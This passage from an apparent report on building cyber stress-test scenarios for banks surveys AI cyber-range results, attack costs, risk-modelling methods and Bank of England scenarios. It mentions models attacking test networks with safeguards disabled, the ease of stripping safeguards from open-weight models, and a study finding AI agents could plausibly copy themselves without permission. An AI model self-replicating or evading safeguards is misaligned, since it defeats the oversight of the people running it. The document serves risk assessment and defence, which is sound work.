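Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* provides a partial check, because its evaluation includes real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges in one test suite, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14% and 17% at each of these levels. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite". Both did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the difficulty labels are probably a poor guide to what a model will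 find difficult. The improvement is large, but many targets are still out of reach, so these results support a more cautious view than the perfect score on Zero Energy does.

### What the simulations leave out

A bank differs from Zero Energy in several ways that would affect an attack:

- **Defenders.** Automated protection ran on the simulated machines, but no security team was watching, and neither people nor AI systems responded to the intrusion.
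- **Safeguards.** AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not show what someone could do with the public versions.
- **Starting position.** A mistake in the set-up let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.
- **Protection.** AISI turned off one set of Windows security features because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest updates.
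- **Size.** The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own premises, whereas most organisations rely on cloud services.
- **Goal.** The models had only to gain control, and did not have to stop a service or corrupt records without anyone noticing.

For a bank, the most important difference is probably that the test network had no defenders. Large banks have staff who monitor their systems and can cut off an intruder. A model that needs 15 hours on an unwatched network may not get that long at a bank, and may need much longer if it has to hide. The earlier ranges also had no defenders, and Crisanto and colleagues add that those ranges imposed no strong penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. None of these results can be used to estimate the probability that a model would get through a bank's live defences, or the damage it would do before someone stopped it.

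Some of the omissions may have made the task harder, since Zero Energy had no real users to make mistakes and none of the old, half-forgotten systems that accumulate in large firms. AISI also thought that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human steering the model could improve the results. A criminal group that bought outside help would not be bound by the rules of the test.

The Bank of England acknowledged these limits in July, when the cyber ranges that models had beaten were still small and undefended. It also cited a May study by METR, which found that AI agents inside leading companies could plausibly start running copies of themselves without permission, but could not do so robustly. The Bank took this as a sign that the best models still struggled to operate covertly for long periods in realistic conditions.

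The Bank nevertheless told firms and authorities not to assume that the limits would last. Models had quickly become better at sustained reasoning, using tools, recovering from errors and completing longer sequences of work. The Bank regarded these abilities as closely related to those a model would still need to attack a defended target covertly, so further progress could quickly remove some of the remaining obstacles and leave firms less time to adapt.

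Events since then have partly supported the Bank. Within five months, models had beaten a network with much stronger security, so weak protection no longer explains their success. It is not yet known whether they could beat active defenders, and AISI has said it will add active defences to its tests. AISI also points out in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a later version of the same model can be noticeably stronger, so a test result can go out of date even without a new release.

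After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the agency wants organisations to reassess their resilience now.

### What an attack costs

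Cost affects likelihood because it limits who can attack and how often they can try. In July 2026 Aldasoro and colleagues estimated that a full attack would use about 100 million tokens. At the prices of the time, that would cost $5,000–$10,000 with Claude Mythos Preview, about a fifth as much with other leading models such as GPT-5.5, and as little as $50–$100 with the cheapest ones.

These prices are per attempt. Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, so each success would have cost roughly $8,000–$17,000 on average at those prices. The cheapest models may not be cheaper per success if they rarely succeed.

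The Zero Energy figures are more useful because AISI recorded the cost of successful runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's cost $429. Thesis9 puts the cost of the fastest run at about $50. The token count is close to what Aldasoro and colleagues assumed, but the cost is a small fraction of their estimate for Mythos Preview, even though the network was harder. The two cost calculations may treat some kinds of token differently, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but only a very large error could account for a fall of this size.

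At $168 a run, a hundred attempts would cost less than $17,000 in computing. An attacker could therefore tolerate a low success rate, particularly against many small firms with similar systems. But the attacker also has to get hold of a capable model without its safeguards, avoid being banned by the provider, find a way to profit and stay out of prison. Failed attempts may also alert the target.

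Access to models is therefore likely to matter more than their price. The Bank of England expects restrictions on the best models to delay misuse but not prevent it, since attackers can steal accounts or get around safeguards. Attackers can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the Bank notes that the safeguards on these are often easy to remove. The UK's AISI estimated in July that the leading open-weight models were about four to seven months behind the best closed models, according to Crisanto and colleagues. If that gap holds, the abilities that AISI measured in December could be available without safeguards before the end of 2027.

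### Attacks since September 2026

For most of 2026, observed attacks fell well short of the capabilities shown in tests. In September, Martin reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June but that cyberattacks had not risen comparably. On 3 November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of the "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had still not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of vulnerabilities.

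Three weeks later, the agency announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attacks affected organisations in several sectors. The attackers used software security professionals had designed for authorised testing, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

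The two November statements do not fit together easily. They may refer to different things, since an attack can use AI without exploiting a newly discovered flaw, or the reports may have reached the agency late. In either case, the lack of a visible rise turned out to be poor evidence that no rise was under way. A scenario designer who had relied on it in September would have had to revise the argument by the end of November.

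The NCSC also said that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that their tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacks. This supports the more sceptical view, which Crisanto and colleagues attribute to some experts, that frontier AI mainly saves time and effort on existing methods. On this view, attackers still have to select a target, keep access and avoid detection, and the leading causes of breaches are still weak authentication and unpatched known flaws. Some large financial institutions therefore think they can manage frontier AI within their existing risk management, although others see a potentially systemic threat.

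The sceptics are right about the causes, and their argument helps correct the idea that AI has made established defences worthless. But it is less reassuring about how often attacks will happen. If most targets have known weaknesses, attackers don't need new methods, only time to find and exploit those weaknesses, and AI saves them time. Penetration testers have found unpatched systems even at some of the UK's most important financial firms. David Chismon, an official at the NCSC, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and that AI-enabled attacks would probably grow as a result.

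The sceptical reading matters most for the most severe stress-test scenarios. Faster use of known methods would produce many more ordinary breaches, but it would produce a rare, system-wide breach only if those methods work against the shared suppliers and infrastructures that many banks rely on. Neither the NCSC's reports nor AISI's ranges establish whether they do.

### A trend without a frequency

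The evidence supports some claims about the direction of change. Several studies found that the length of cyber tasks models can complete has doubled every few months. Between the spring and the end of 2026, models went from sometimes succeeding in attacks on a weakly defended simulated network to succeeding every time against a hardened one, and a successful attack on the hardened network cost hundreds of dollars. Since September, officials have seen more attackers using AI. A board would now have little support for calling an AI-enabled break-in at a large company implausible.

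No AI-run attack is publicly known to have disrupted the whole financial system, so there is still no base rate for a system-wide attack. Only about a year has passed since Anthropic reported the espionage campaign, and models gained new capabilities during that year. Even if the chance of a system-wide attack that year had been one in three, the most likely result would still have been no attack, so the absence of one rules out very little.

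Test results estimate the chance that a model succeeds on a particular network once someone has set it to work, but not how many people would try or whom they would target. Likelihood also depends on motive. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient, but thinks it unlikely to change their goals fundamentally. Criminals who live on ransoms and fraud gain little from halting a country's payments, while a hostile state might want to halt them. An attacker could also cause wide disruption accidentally by damaging a supplier without knowing how many banks depended on it.

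Techniques such as expert elicitation can still turn this evidence into a probability, but the result depends heavily on the experts' judgement about attackers' intentions and banks' defences. A supervisor can cite AISI for the claim that a model can take over a hardened, unmonitored network in less than a day, but has no comparable source for whether such an attack would stop payments once in 20 years or once in 200.

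## Choosing among possible scenarios

Economists have developed several ways to calculate which scenarios are severe but plausible. They designed these methods for loans and investments, where decades of data let them estimate how likely different combinations of bad events are. People who write cyber scenarios have little such data and usually rely on structured judgement. The calculations are still useful to them because they give "plausible" an exact meaning, which makes it easier to see what is missing when someone calls a cyberattack plausible.

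### Searching for the worst loss

The Basel Committee wanted stress scenarios to be plausible and severe, and to suggest ways of reducing risk. Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009), in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, turned these requirements into a calculation. They thought that designers who pick scenarios by hand may copy past events and miss harmful ones that have not happened yet, or may invent very unlikely events and leave managers unsure whether to act on alarming results.

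Their method begins with the risk factors that affect a bank's loans, such as GDP and interest rates. To measure how unusual a scenario is, they use the Mahalanobis distance, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between the scenario and the average, allowing for the way the factors usually move together:

Maha(r) = √[(r − μ)ᵀ · Cov⁻¹ · (r − μ)]

Here r is the list of values in the scenario, μ is the list of expected values, and Cov is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each factor varies and how closely each pair of factors moves together. The greater the distance, the less plausible the scenario.

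Suppose that unemployment and loan defaults have a correlation of 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. If both rise by two standard deviations, the scenario's Mahalanobis distance is 2.1. If one rises by two standard deviations and the other falls by two, the distance is 6.3. The individual changes are equally unusual in both scenarios, but the second combination goes against the usual pattern.

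The user then sets a limit, k, and a computer searches the scenarios with a distance of k or less for the one with the lowest expected profit. Breuer and colleagues tried this on loans worth 1 million euros to 100 borrowers. They compared loans in euros with loans in Swiss francs, and weaker borrowers (rated B+, with a 2% chance of default) with stronger ones (rated BBB+, with a 0.1% chance). They first tested a hand-picked scenario with a 3% fall in GDP and a distance of 5.42, then searched for the worst case at the same distance.

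| Loans | Expected profit (€) | Profit if GDP falls 3% (€) | Profit in the worst case at the same distance (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss francs, B+ | 16,001 | 15,950 | −98,101 |
| Swiss francs, BBB+ | 15,999 | 15,870 | −95,591 |
| Euros, B+ | 16,000 | 14,249 | 13,291 |
| Euros, BBB+ | 16,000 | 15,811 | 15,626 |

The recession hardly affected the Swiss franc loans, but in the worst case the bank lost almost 10% of what it had lent, more than the 8% it had to hold as capital against them. The main cause was the exchange rate, because when the franc rises, borrowers who earn euros owe more in euros and are more likely to default. A bank that tested only a recession would have concluded that these loans were safe.

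The search can also find dangers that appear only when several things go wrong together. With a limit of 4, the exchange rate alone accounted for 65% of the worst-case loss on franc loans to weaker borrowers, and each of the other factors alone accounted for less than 1%. About a third of the loss therefore came from the factors moving together.

Breuer and colleagues also solved a problem with earlier versions of the method, which set the limit by probability instead of distance. Under those versions, two managers with the same bond portfolio could describe interest and exchange rates with 150 factors or with 310, and the second would calculate a maximum loss 1.4 times as large. This problem would matter a great deal for cyber risk, because there is no agreed list of variables that describe an attack. Breuer and colleagues also showed that when a scenario specifies a change in only one factor,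 such as GDP, the most plausible choice is to give every other factor its expected value given that change.

The user still has to set the distance limit, k. This choice is easier to debate than plausibility in general but no easier to settle, and the results can depend heavily on it. For franc loans to the stronger borrowers, the worst case within a distance of 4 was still a profit of €13,859, but within a distance of 6 it was a loss of €135,203. The exchange rate moved in opposite directions in the two cases.

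The distance is also only as reliable as the data used to calculate it. The 3% fall in GDP was 5.42 standard deviations from the average, and if GDP followed a normal distribution, a fall that large would happen about once in 30 million years. The paper's distribution was not exactly normal, so that figure overstates how rare the fall was, but the model, which was based on past data, still made it look almost impossible. Yet in 2009, the year the paper appeared, output fell by more than 3% both in Austria, where the authors worked, and in the euro area as a whole.

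### Other methods that need a distribution

*A Severity Function Approach to Scenario Selection* (Mokinski, 2017), a poster from Germany's central bank, treats severity and plausibility separately. A forecasting model estimates how probable each scenario is, and the user supplies a function that scores how severe it is. A scenario is plausible if its probability is non-negligible, but someone still has to decide which probabilities are negligible.

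Thomas Breuer and Imre Csiszár went further in *Systematic stress tests with entropic plausibility constraints* (2013) by replacing the single scenario with a probability distribution. They start from a reference distribution ν and consider every distribution Q whose relative entropy, a measure of how far Q departs from ν, is at most k. Among these, they find the one with the largest expected loss. This distribution multiplies the weight of each outcome under ν by a factor proportional to e^(θL), where L is the loss and θ depends on k, so the outcomes with the largest losses gain the most weight.

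This method allows for error in the reference distribution, which makes it attractive for a poorly understood risk. But if extreme losses are common enough, the average of e^(θL) is infinite for every positive θ. The worst expected loss is then also infinite, however small a departure from the reference distribution the user allows. Cyber losses may well behave like this, since a few events account for much of the total.

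In *Stress scenario selection by empirical likelihood* (2015), Glasserman, Kang and Kang work backwards from the loss, as in a reverse stress test. They average the market conditions in past periods when a portfolio lost more than a chosen amount. They then use empirical likelihood, which reweights the observations instead of assuming a particular distribution, to find a region that probably contains the true average. To reach losses more extreme than those on record, they scale this region by a factor that depends on how often extreme values occur. The method needs a good number of past losses to average.

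In *Systematic scenario selection* (2015), Flood and Korenko choose a level of severity, spread a grid of scenarios over the combinations of shocks at that level, and run each one through a bank's models. They don't need to know in advance which conditions would hurt the bank most, and the bank is less likely to overlook a whole region of harmful combinations than it would be with three or four hand-picked scenarios. But a grid of manageable size becomes sparser as factors are added, and the designer still needs a joint distribution to decide which combinations are equally severe.

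### What cyber risk lacks

These methods all depend on a joint distribution, which describes how likely each combination of risk factors is, and that distribution has to stay much the same between the years in the data and the period of the test. Breuer and colleagues used GDP, two interest rates and an exchange rate, all of which statisticians measure regularly. The equivalents for a cyberattack might include how many firms it reaches, how long services stay down and whether the back-ups survive, but there is no long official series for any of these.

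The limited data available go out of date quickly. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) found widely divergent values for the same statistic when they collected such figures for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They warn that sources more than a year old may not reflect the current situation, and that ransom payments can fluctuate wildly from year to year. Frontier AI makes the data go out of date even faster, because the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete has been doubling every few months.

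Cyber risk also has too few observations. If a designer estimates the covariance matrix for n factors from n or fewer events, the matrix has no inverse, so the Mahalanobis distance cannot be calculated. With ten factors, the designer would need at least 11 attacks to calculate it and many more for a reliable result. No AI-run attack on the whole financial system has yet been recorded, and records of ordinary breaches provide little evidence of how failures at different banks would coincide, which is the part of the matrix that a system-wide test depends on.

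Finally, the methods assume that no opponent reacts to what the bank does. An exchange rate does not move because a particular bank has lent in francs, but an attacker may choose a bank because it is weak, and may change approach once the bank has fixed the weakness. Murray and colleagues give the example of a ransomware group that was known for both encrypting and stealing its victims' data and now increasingly only steals it. If a bank used a worst-case search to decide where to spend its money, the spending would change which attacks were likely. Financial markets also react to banks, since many banks selling at once will push prices down, but these price moves are not aimed at a particular bank's weaknesses.

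Designers have better data about some of the harm. Eisenbach and colleagues had data on every Fedwire payment from 2018, enough to measure how unusual a bank's cash shortage would be. A designer with similar data could choose a shortage that is extreme by historical standards, but would still have to judge how likely an attack was to cause it.

### Causal networks and scored experts

According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Developing Scenarios for the Insurance Industry* (2021), scenarios are stories about how the future might develop, built on a coherent set of assumptions. Keeping the assumptions coherent is hard without data to check them against. In *Coherent Stress Testing* (2010), the economist Riccardo Rebonato proposed doing so with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of events joined by arrows from causes to effects.

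For each event in the network, experts estimate how probable it is given each combination of its direct causes. Multiplying these estimates gives the probability of any complete scenario. Ten events that either happen or don't can combine in 1,024 ways, so an expert would need to supply 1,023 probabilities without the network, but 40 are enough with it if no event has more than two direct causes.

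The network also shows where an expert's beliefs contradict each other. An expert may think that a certain supplier will probably fail and that its failure would almost certainly cause a long payments outage, but also that such an outage is very unlikely. A board that sees these beliefs side by side can ask which one to give up. Rebonato defended using subjective probabilities because managers who have no idea how likely a scenario is will struggle to decide what to do about it.

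The probabilities are still opinions, and the diagram can be wrong in ways that more careful estimates would not correct. If its designers leave out an arrow, for example because they don't know that two suppliers use the same data centre, the network will treat linked failures as independent and make a joint failure look far too unlikely.

The best-known way of finding out whose opinions to trust is the one Roger Cooke set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991):

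1. Experts answer the questions of interest along with test questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn.
2. For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true answer nine times out of ten.
3. The organisers score each expert on how often the true answers fall where they should, and on how narrow the ranges are.
4. They combine the answers to the questions of interest, giving more weight to experts with higher scores and often none to those with very poor ones.

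This system gives a famous specialist whose ranges miss half the answers less weight than an obscure one whose ranges contain the answers as often as claimed. Its weakness is that organisers can test experts on questions such as how many incidents firms will report next quarter, but cannot show that skill at such questions carries over to an unprecedented kind of attack.

Many panels skip the scoring and rely on discussion. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces the main ingredients of this approach to the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and see one another's views anonymously between rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a Delphi panel of 272 international experts, who judged finance to be among the three most vulnerable sectors. For 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, they put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years (for example,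 more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses) at 10% or more if current trends continued. Their estimate for weapons and cyberattacks stayed above 10% even in a scenario with practical safeguards.

Another panel was considerably less worried. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. Experts gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. Multiplying the two suggests a probability of roughly 15% by 2031 for an event of any kind, including some far smaller than a million deaths. The larger panel gave at least 10% for each of 18 separate risks.

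Part of the difference may come from the questions, since one panel had to imagine a single event and the other could count harm that builds up gradually. A supervisor who consulted only one panel might not realise how much the answer depends on the panel and the wording.

### How an incident could have gone worse

Designers can avoid most of the argument about probabilities by starting from a real event and changing one detail. Lloyd's and the risk modelling company RMS recommended this to insurers in *Reimagining history* (2017), calling it "downward counterfactual" analysis. It involves working out how a past event could have been worse, whereas people looking back at a bad event usually consider how they could have avoided it.

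A well-known candidate is the WannaCry ransomware, which spread around the world in May 2017 and disrupted about a third of England's NHS trusts. A security researcher stopped it by activating a "kill switch" in the software, without knowing beforehand that this would stop it. The UK's National Audit Office concluded that the attack could have caused more disruption if he had not. A board could hardly call a longer WannaCry fanciful, since the scenario changes only whether the researcher happened to activate the kill switch.

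Altering a near miss to create a scenario is most convincing when the change is small. Designers who also move the attack to a busier day, add a second supplier and make the back-ups fail may end up with a scenario no better supported than an invented one, and there is no rule for when to stop. Near misses also help less with attacks run by AI. The campaigns that Anthropic and Gambit Security reported were aimed at information, so a version in which payments stopped would require attackers with a different goal as well as worse luck for the victims.

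### Models of AI-assisted attacks

In 2025 and 2026, researchers began to combine expert judgement with causal networks to estimate how much AI adds to cyber risk. The general idea comes from nuclear engineering, where a 1975 US study of reactor safety broke a catastrophic accident into smaller events, estimated each one and combined the results. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that this works when engineers can list in advance the ways a system might fail. They do not think that is possible for general-purpose AI, and they find no consensus on the best way to model its risks.

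The attempt by Murray and colleagues, led by the non-profit organisation SaferAI, is among the most detailed so far. They modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. The expected yearly loss from each kind is the product of four numbers:

loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

An attacker has to complete every necessary step to succeed, so the probability of success is the product of the probabilities of each step, given that the previous steps have worked. Small improvements therefore compound. Raising an attacker's chance at each of ten steps from 90% to 95% raises the overall chance of success from 35% to 60%.

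*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, describes the method in full. The researchers first estimated each number assuming attackers gain nothing from AI, using reports from security companies, law enforcement and the media, mostly from the previous two or three years. To estimate how the numbers would change as AI improved, they used two sets of test tasks for AI models: Cybench, which has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws. They asked experts to estimate how well an attacker would do at each step using a model that could solve a particular task.

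The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. Each was asked for about 50 estimates for a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. For each estimate, the expert gave a best guess, the highest and lowest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. The experts then discussed their answers in a workshop and gave a final set. Because this took so much work, the researchers used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for the other eight scenarios, instructing it to answer as five imaginary specialists. One human expert then checked for implausible values.

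To combine the answers, a computer repeatedly picked one of the nine experts at random, with equal weight, then drew values from that expert's ranges and multiplied them. The researchers checked whether experts who disagreed with the group gave wider ranges, as they arguably should, and found that this varied greatly among experts. They had no test questions with known answers, so it is unclear which experts were well calibrated.

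The AI systems available in late 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest proportional rise in amateur phishing. A system that could solve every task would increase losses further. None of the four factors was the main cause of the increase in every scenario. AI sometimes brought in more attackers, sometimes made attacks more likely to succeed and sometimes made them more damaging.

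In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms, AI appeared to reduce the expected loss. The simulated experts' stated reason was that current tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The researchers think a flaw in the procedure also contributed, because the simulated experts' ranges were often narrower than the baseline ranges, which lowered the average. The result is therefore weak evidence that large firms face less risk.

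For the one scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as large. The simulated results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low, unless the human experts were wrong. Human experts also became less certain as they imagined more capable AI, while the simulated experts' uncertainty showed no clear pattern.

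Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and published them partly so that experts can see where they disagree. The models estimate the average yearly loss, but a stress test designer needs to know about rare and extreme events, which the researchers think they should model separately. The models also leave out improvements in defence and assume that attackers have full access to the AI.

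Attacks that have never happened pose the most serious difficulty. The researchers favoured scenarios that were historically common and removed those they considered unrealistic, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure. They acknowledge that if the baseline number of attackers is zero, there is no obvious way to choose how many to assume once AI is available. An AI-run attack on something many banks depend on has the same problem and is not among the nine scenarios.

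Other researchers want to use such models to decide when an AI system is too dangerous. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, examined the limits AI companies have set for themselves. They found that many of these limits were only weakly connected to evidence and often relied only on capability tests or narrow scenarios. They propose instead a Bayesian network whose probabilities come from capability tests and simulated attacks, and are updated by analysts as new evidence arrives.

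Their worked example breaks AI's effect on phishing into parts that analysts could measure, including how realistic the messages are, how well attackers can personalise them, how much of the operation they can automate, and how AI helps defenders. Unlike Murray and colleagues, they include countermeasures in the analysis from the start. But they do not propose a definitive threshold, and phishing is a common attack with plenty of data. The example therefore offers a way to organise evidence more than an estimate that a supervisor could use.

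In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues add that Bayesian networks become harder to calculate as they grow, and that well-calibrated expert estimates to fill them are hard to get. The second problem applies to both models, since SaferAI's scenarios are also Bayesian networks.

### How well forecasters have predicted AI

All of these models depend on expert judgement, so its track record matters. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts in October. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

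Todd included his own August 2025 forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was more optimistic than most forecasts, but the score reached 94% in September 2026. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take a person three hours, with an 80% success rate. AI reached that level in April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open mathematical problem was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

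He attributes many of his forecasting errors to caution about trends. Progress had accelerated in 2024, and he often picked a number halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one, but the faster trend continued. He also hadn't fully appreciated that, on the curve these scores follow, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. After correcting both mistakes, he made more accurate forecasts.

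Forecasters underestimated AI progress in cybersecurity in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of 421 people, most of whom worked or studied in AI. Their median forecasts were close to the results on four of five sets of test tasks. The exception was Cybench, a hacking test, where they expected a top score of 62% by the end of 2025 and the result was 82%. Some had not extrapolated the existing trend, and others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores.

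This affects Murray and colleagues' estimates, which use Cybench. Their "state of the art" model solved 55% of the tasks. The two percentages may not count attempts in the same way, but that model was probably out of date within months. They limited the problem by asking experts what would follow if AI reached a certain level, rather than when it would. An analyst can therefore look up the estimate for a more capable model without asking the experts again, at least until models can solve every task.

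Other researchers have put the same kind of question to larger panels. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 leading forecasters estimated how particular AI abilities would change the risk of a human-caused epidemic. These estimates are hard to check because such epidemics are so rare. Epoch AI notes that biology experts and superforecasters drastically underestimated how much AI would help people in this field.

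People can underestimate what AI can do without underestimating the harm it will cause. In December 2025, forecasters on a RAND platform began estimating the chance that a state-backed, AI-enabled attack would significantly disrupt critical infrastructure in a G20 country before July 2026. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) records a final crowd forecast of 4%, and the question resolved as "no", although even a two-hour outage could have counted. But one question is little evidence of forecasting skill, and this one excluded attacks by criminals, so a disruptive AI-enabled attack may still have occurred.

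The Forecasting Research Institute's experts also expected the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 if AI progressed slowly and $70 billion if it progressed rapidly. Even the higher forecast implies growth of about 22% a year, slower than the roughly 27% a year since 2022. This looks similar to Todd's habit of expecting a fast trend to fade, though the experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown.

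Some forecasts have overestimated the pace of AI progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, assessed their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that events had moved at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. A supervisor who made every expert estimate more alarming could therefore overestimate the threat.

Specialist knowledge may not make forecasts much more accurate either. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. This strengthens the case for scoring panel members instead of choosing them by reputation. Scoring is harder for AI-enabled attacks because, as the National Academies' *AI Will Elevate Near-Term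 Cybersecurity Risks* warns, the capabilities are developing faster than the means of measuring them.

AI systems may eventually make better panellists than they did for Murray and colleagues. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. It lists conditional forecasts, which predict what will follow if something else happens, as an open challenge. All the questions in the cyber risk models are conditional.

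### The methods compared

| Method | Inputs needed | Output | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-loss search (Breuer and colleagues) | Joint distribution of risk factors, loss model, distance limit | The most harmful scenario within the limit | Past data make a new kind of event look impossible |
| Entropy limit (Breuer and Csiszár) | Reference distribution, loss model, entropy limit | The most harmful distribution within the limit | The answer is infinite if extreme losses are too common |
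| Empirical likelihood (Glasserman, Kang and Kang) | Many past losses and the conditions at the time | The likeliest conditions behind a large loss | Too few large losses to average |
| Grid search (Flood and Korenko) | Joint distribution, level of severity | A spread of equally severe scenarios | Too many factors for the grid to cover |
| Causal network (Rebonato) | Diagram of causes, experts' conditional probabilities | Probability of each complete story | A missing link hides failures that would happen together |
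| Scored experts (Cooke) | Experts, test questions with known answers | Weighted estimates with ranges | Skill on the test questions does not carry over |
| Near-miss analysis (Lloyd's and RMS) | A well-documented incident | A worse version of it | No rule for how much to change |
| AI cyber risk models (Murray and colleagues) | Baseline data, AI test scores, expert or simulated estimates | Expected yearly loss with and without AI | No baseline for attacks that have never happened |
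| AI risk thresholds (Jackson and colleagues) | Diagram of causes, AI evaluations, threat data | Risk estimates to compare with a limit | Evaluations lag behind what AI can do |

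## Setting severity for attacks carried out by AI

The Bank of England and the ESRB both published scenarios for AI-enabled attacks in July 2026. The scenarios describe in words how events might unfold and give no probabilities. A firm deciding how severe to make its own tests can still learn something from them, because authorities have published little else about how bad an AI-enabled attack might be.

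### How AI could move the bar

In its July report, the Bank of England told firms to keep basing their cyber resilience and recovery work on severe but plausible scenarios. Frontier AI may change which scenarios qualify, because it makes "faster, larger-scale and more correlated disruption" more credible. An attack that stopped ten banks at once would always have been severe, but a board may now find it harder to dismiss as implausible.

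The Bank had evidence for greater speed and scale. In one of AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 worked out how a piece of software operated in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, a task that would take a human expert about 12 hours. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 bugs in one month, about 20 times its usual number. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, recorded 26 vulnerabilities in its May 2026 update instead of the usual handful, and AI models scanning its code found most of them. Defenders found these flaws, but attackers with similar models could look for them too.

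The argument for greater correlation depends less on AI itself, because firms already share dependencies. AI makes it more likely that an attacker will find a flaw in a shared dependency and exploit it widely before firms can fix it.

The Bank did not estimate how much more severe a plausible attack has become, so a firm that has tested a two-day outage cannot tell from the report whether it should now test four days or ten. The Bank did warn firms not to treat frontier AI as a minor extension of the existing threat, or to assume that the risk will stay at its current level. A firm that adjusts its scenarios for AI only once would be making that assumption.

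### The Bank's three scenarios

Three conditions separate the Bank's scenarios.

- How much further models improve. Attackers need only one weakness that defenders have overlooked, so they would gain most if models overcame their remaining limits.
- How quickly attackers get hold of capable models. They could do so through stolen accounts, leaked models or open-weight ones. The Bank notes that open-weight models are cheaper to run, so they could become dangerous before they match the best closed models.
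- How quickly firms adapt. To fix a flaw, a firm has to confirm that it is real, judge how serious it is, find the affected systems, and then write, test and install the repair. Every step that still needs a person becomes more costly as attackers speed up.

In the best case, models do not rapidly gain new offensive abilities, existing abilities do not spread quickly to attackers, and defenders keep up. Major firms, key suppliers and important open-source projects fix weaknesses faster than attackers can exploit them at scale, so the backlog of unfixed flaws stays roughly stable. Firms still have to patch constantly and divert money to defence, which strains them. They may also come to rely on the same few AI companies for their security, creating a new common dependency. Attacks on other industries could leave some companies struggling to repay their debts, but this would have little effect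 on banks.

In the middle scenario, models improve but still cannot reliably run attacks at scale against well-defended targets. Large firms and major suppliers adapt, while others fall behind. The main danger comes from shared dependencies, and an attacker might not have to breach any bank directly. Several banks could lose a service because an attacker compromised their supplier, because the supplier shut the service down as a precaution, or because the banks were all struggling to patch and reconnect their systems at the same time.

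In the worst case, models improve rapidly, attackers get them quickly and firms do not adapt in time. Known but unfixed flaws pile up, including in software that much of the sector uses. Attackers may then exploit the same weakness at several firms at once, or firms may have to install patches before testing them properly. Suppliers may be unable to help all their customers at the same time. Disruption could spread through payments, trading, clearing and settlement, and confidence could suffer if nobody knew the extent of the damage.

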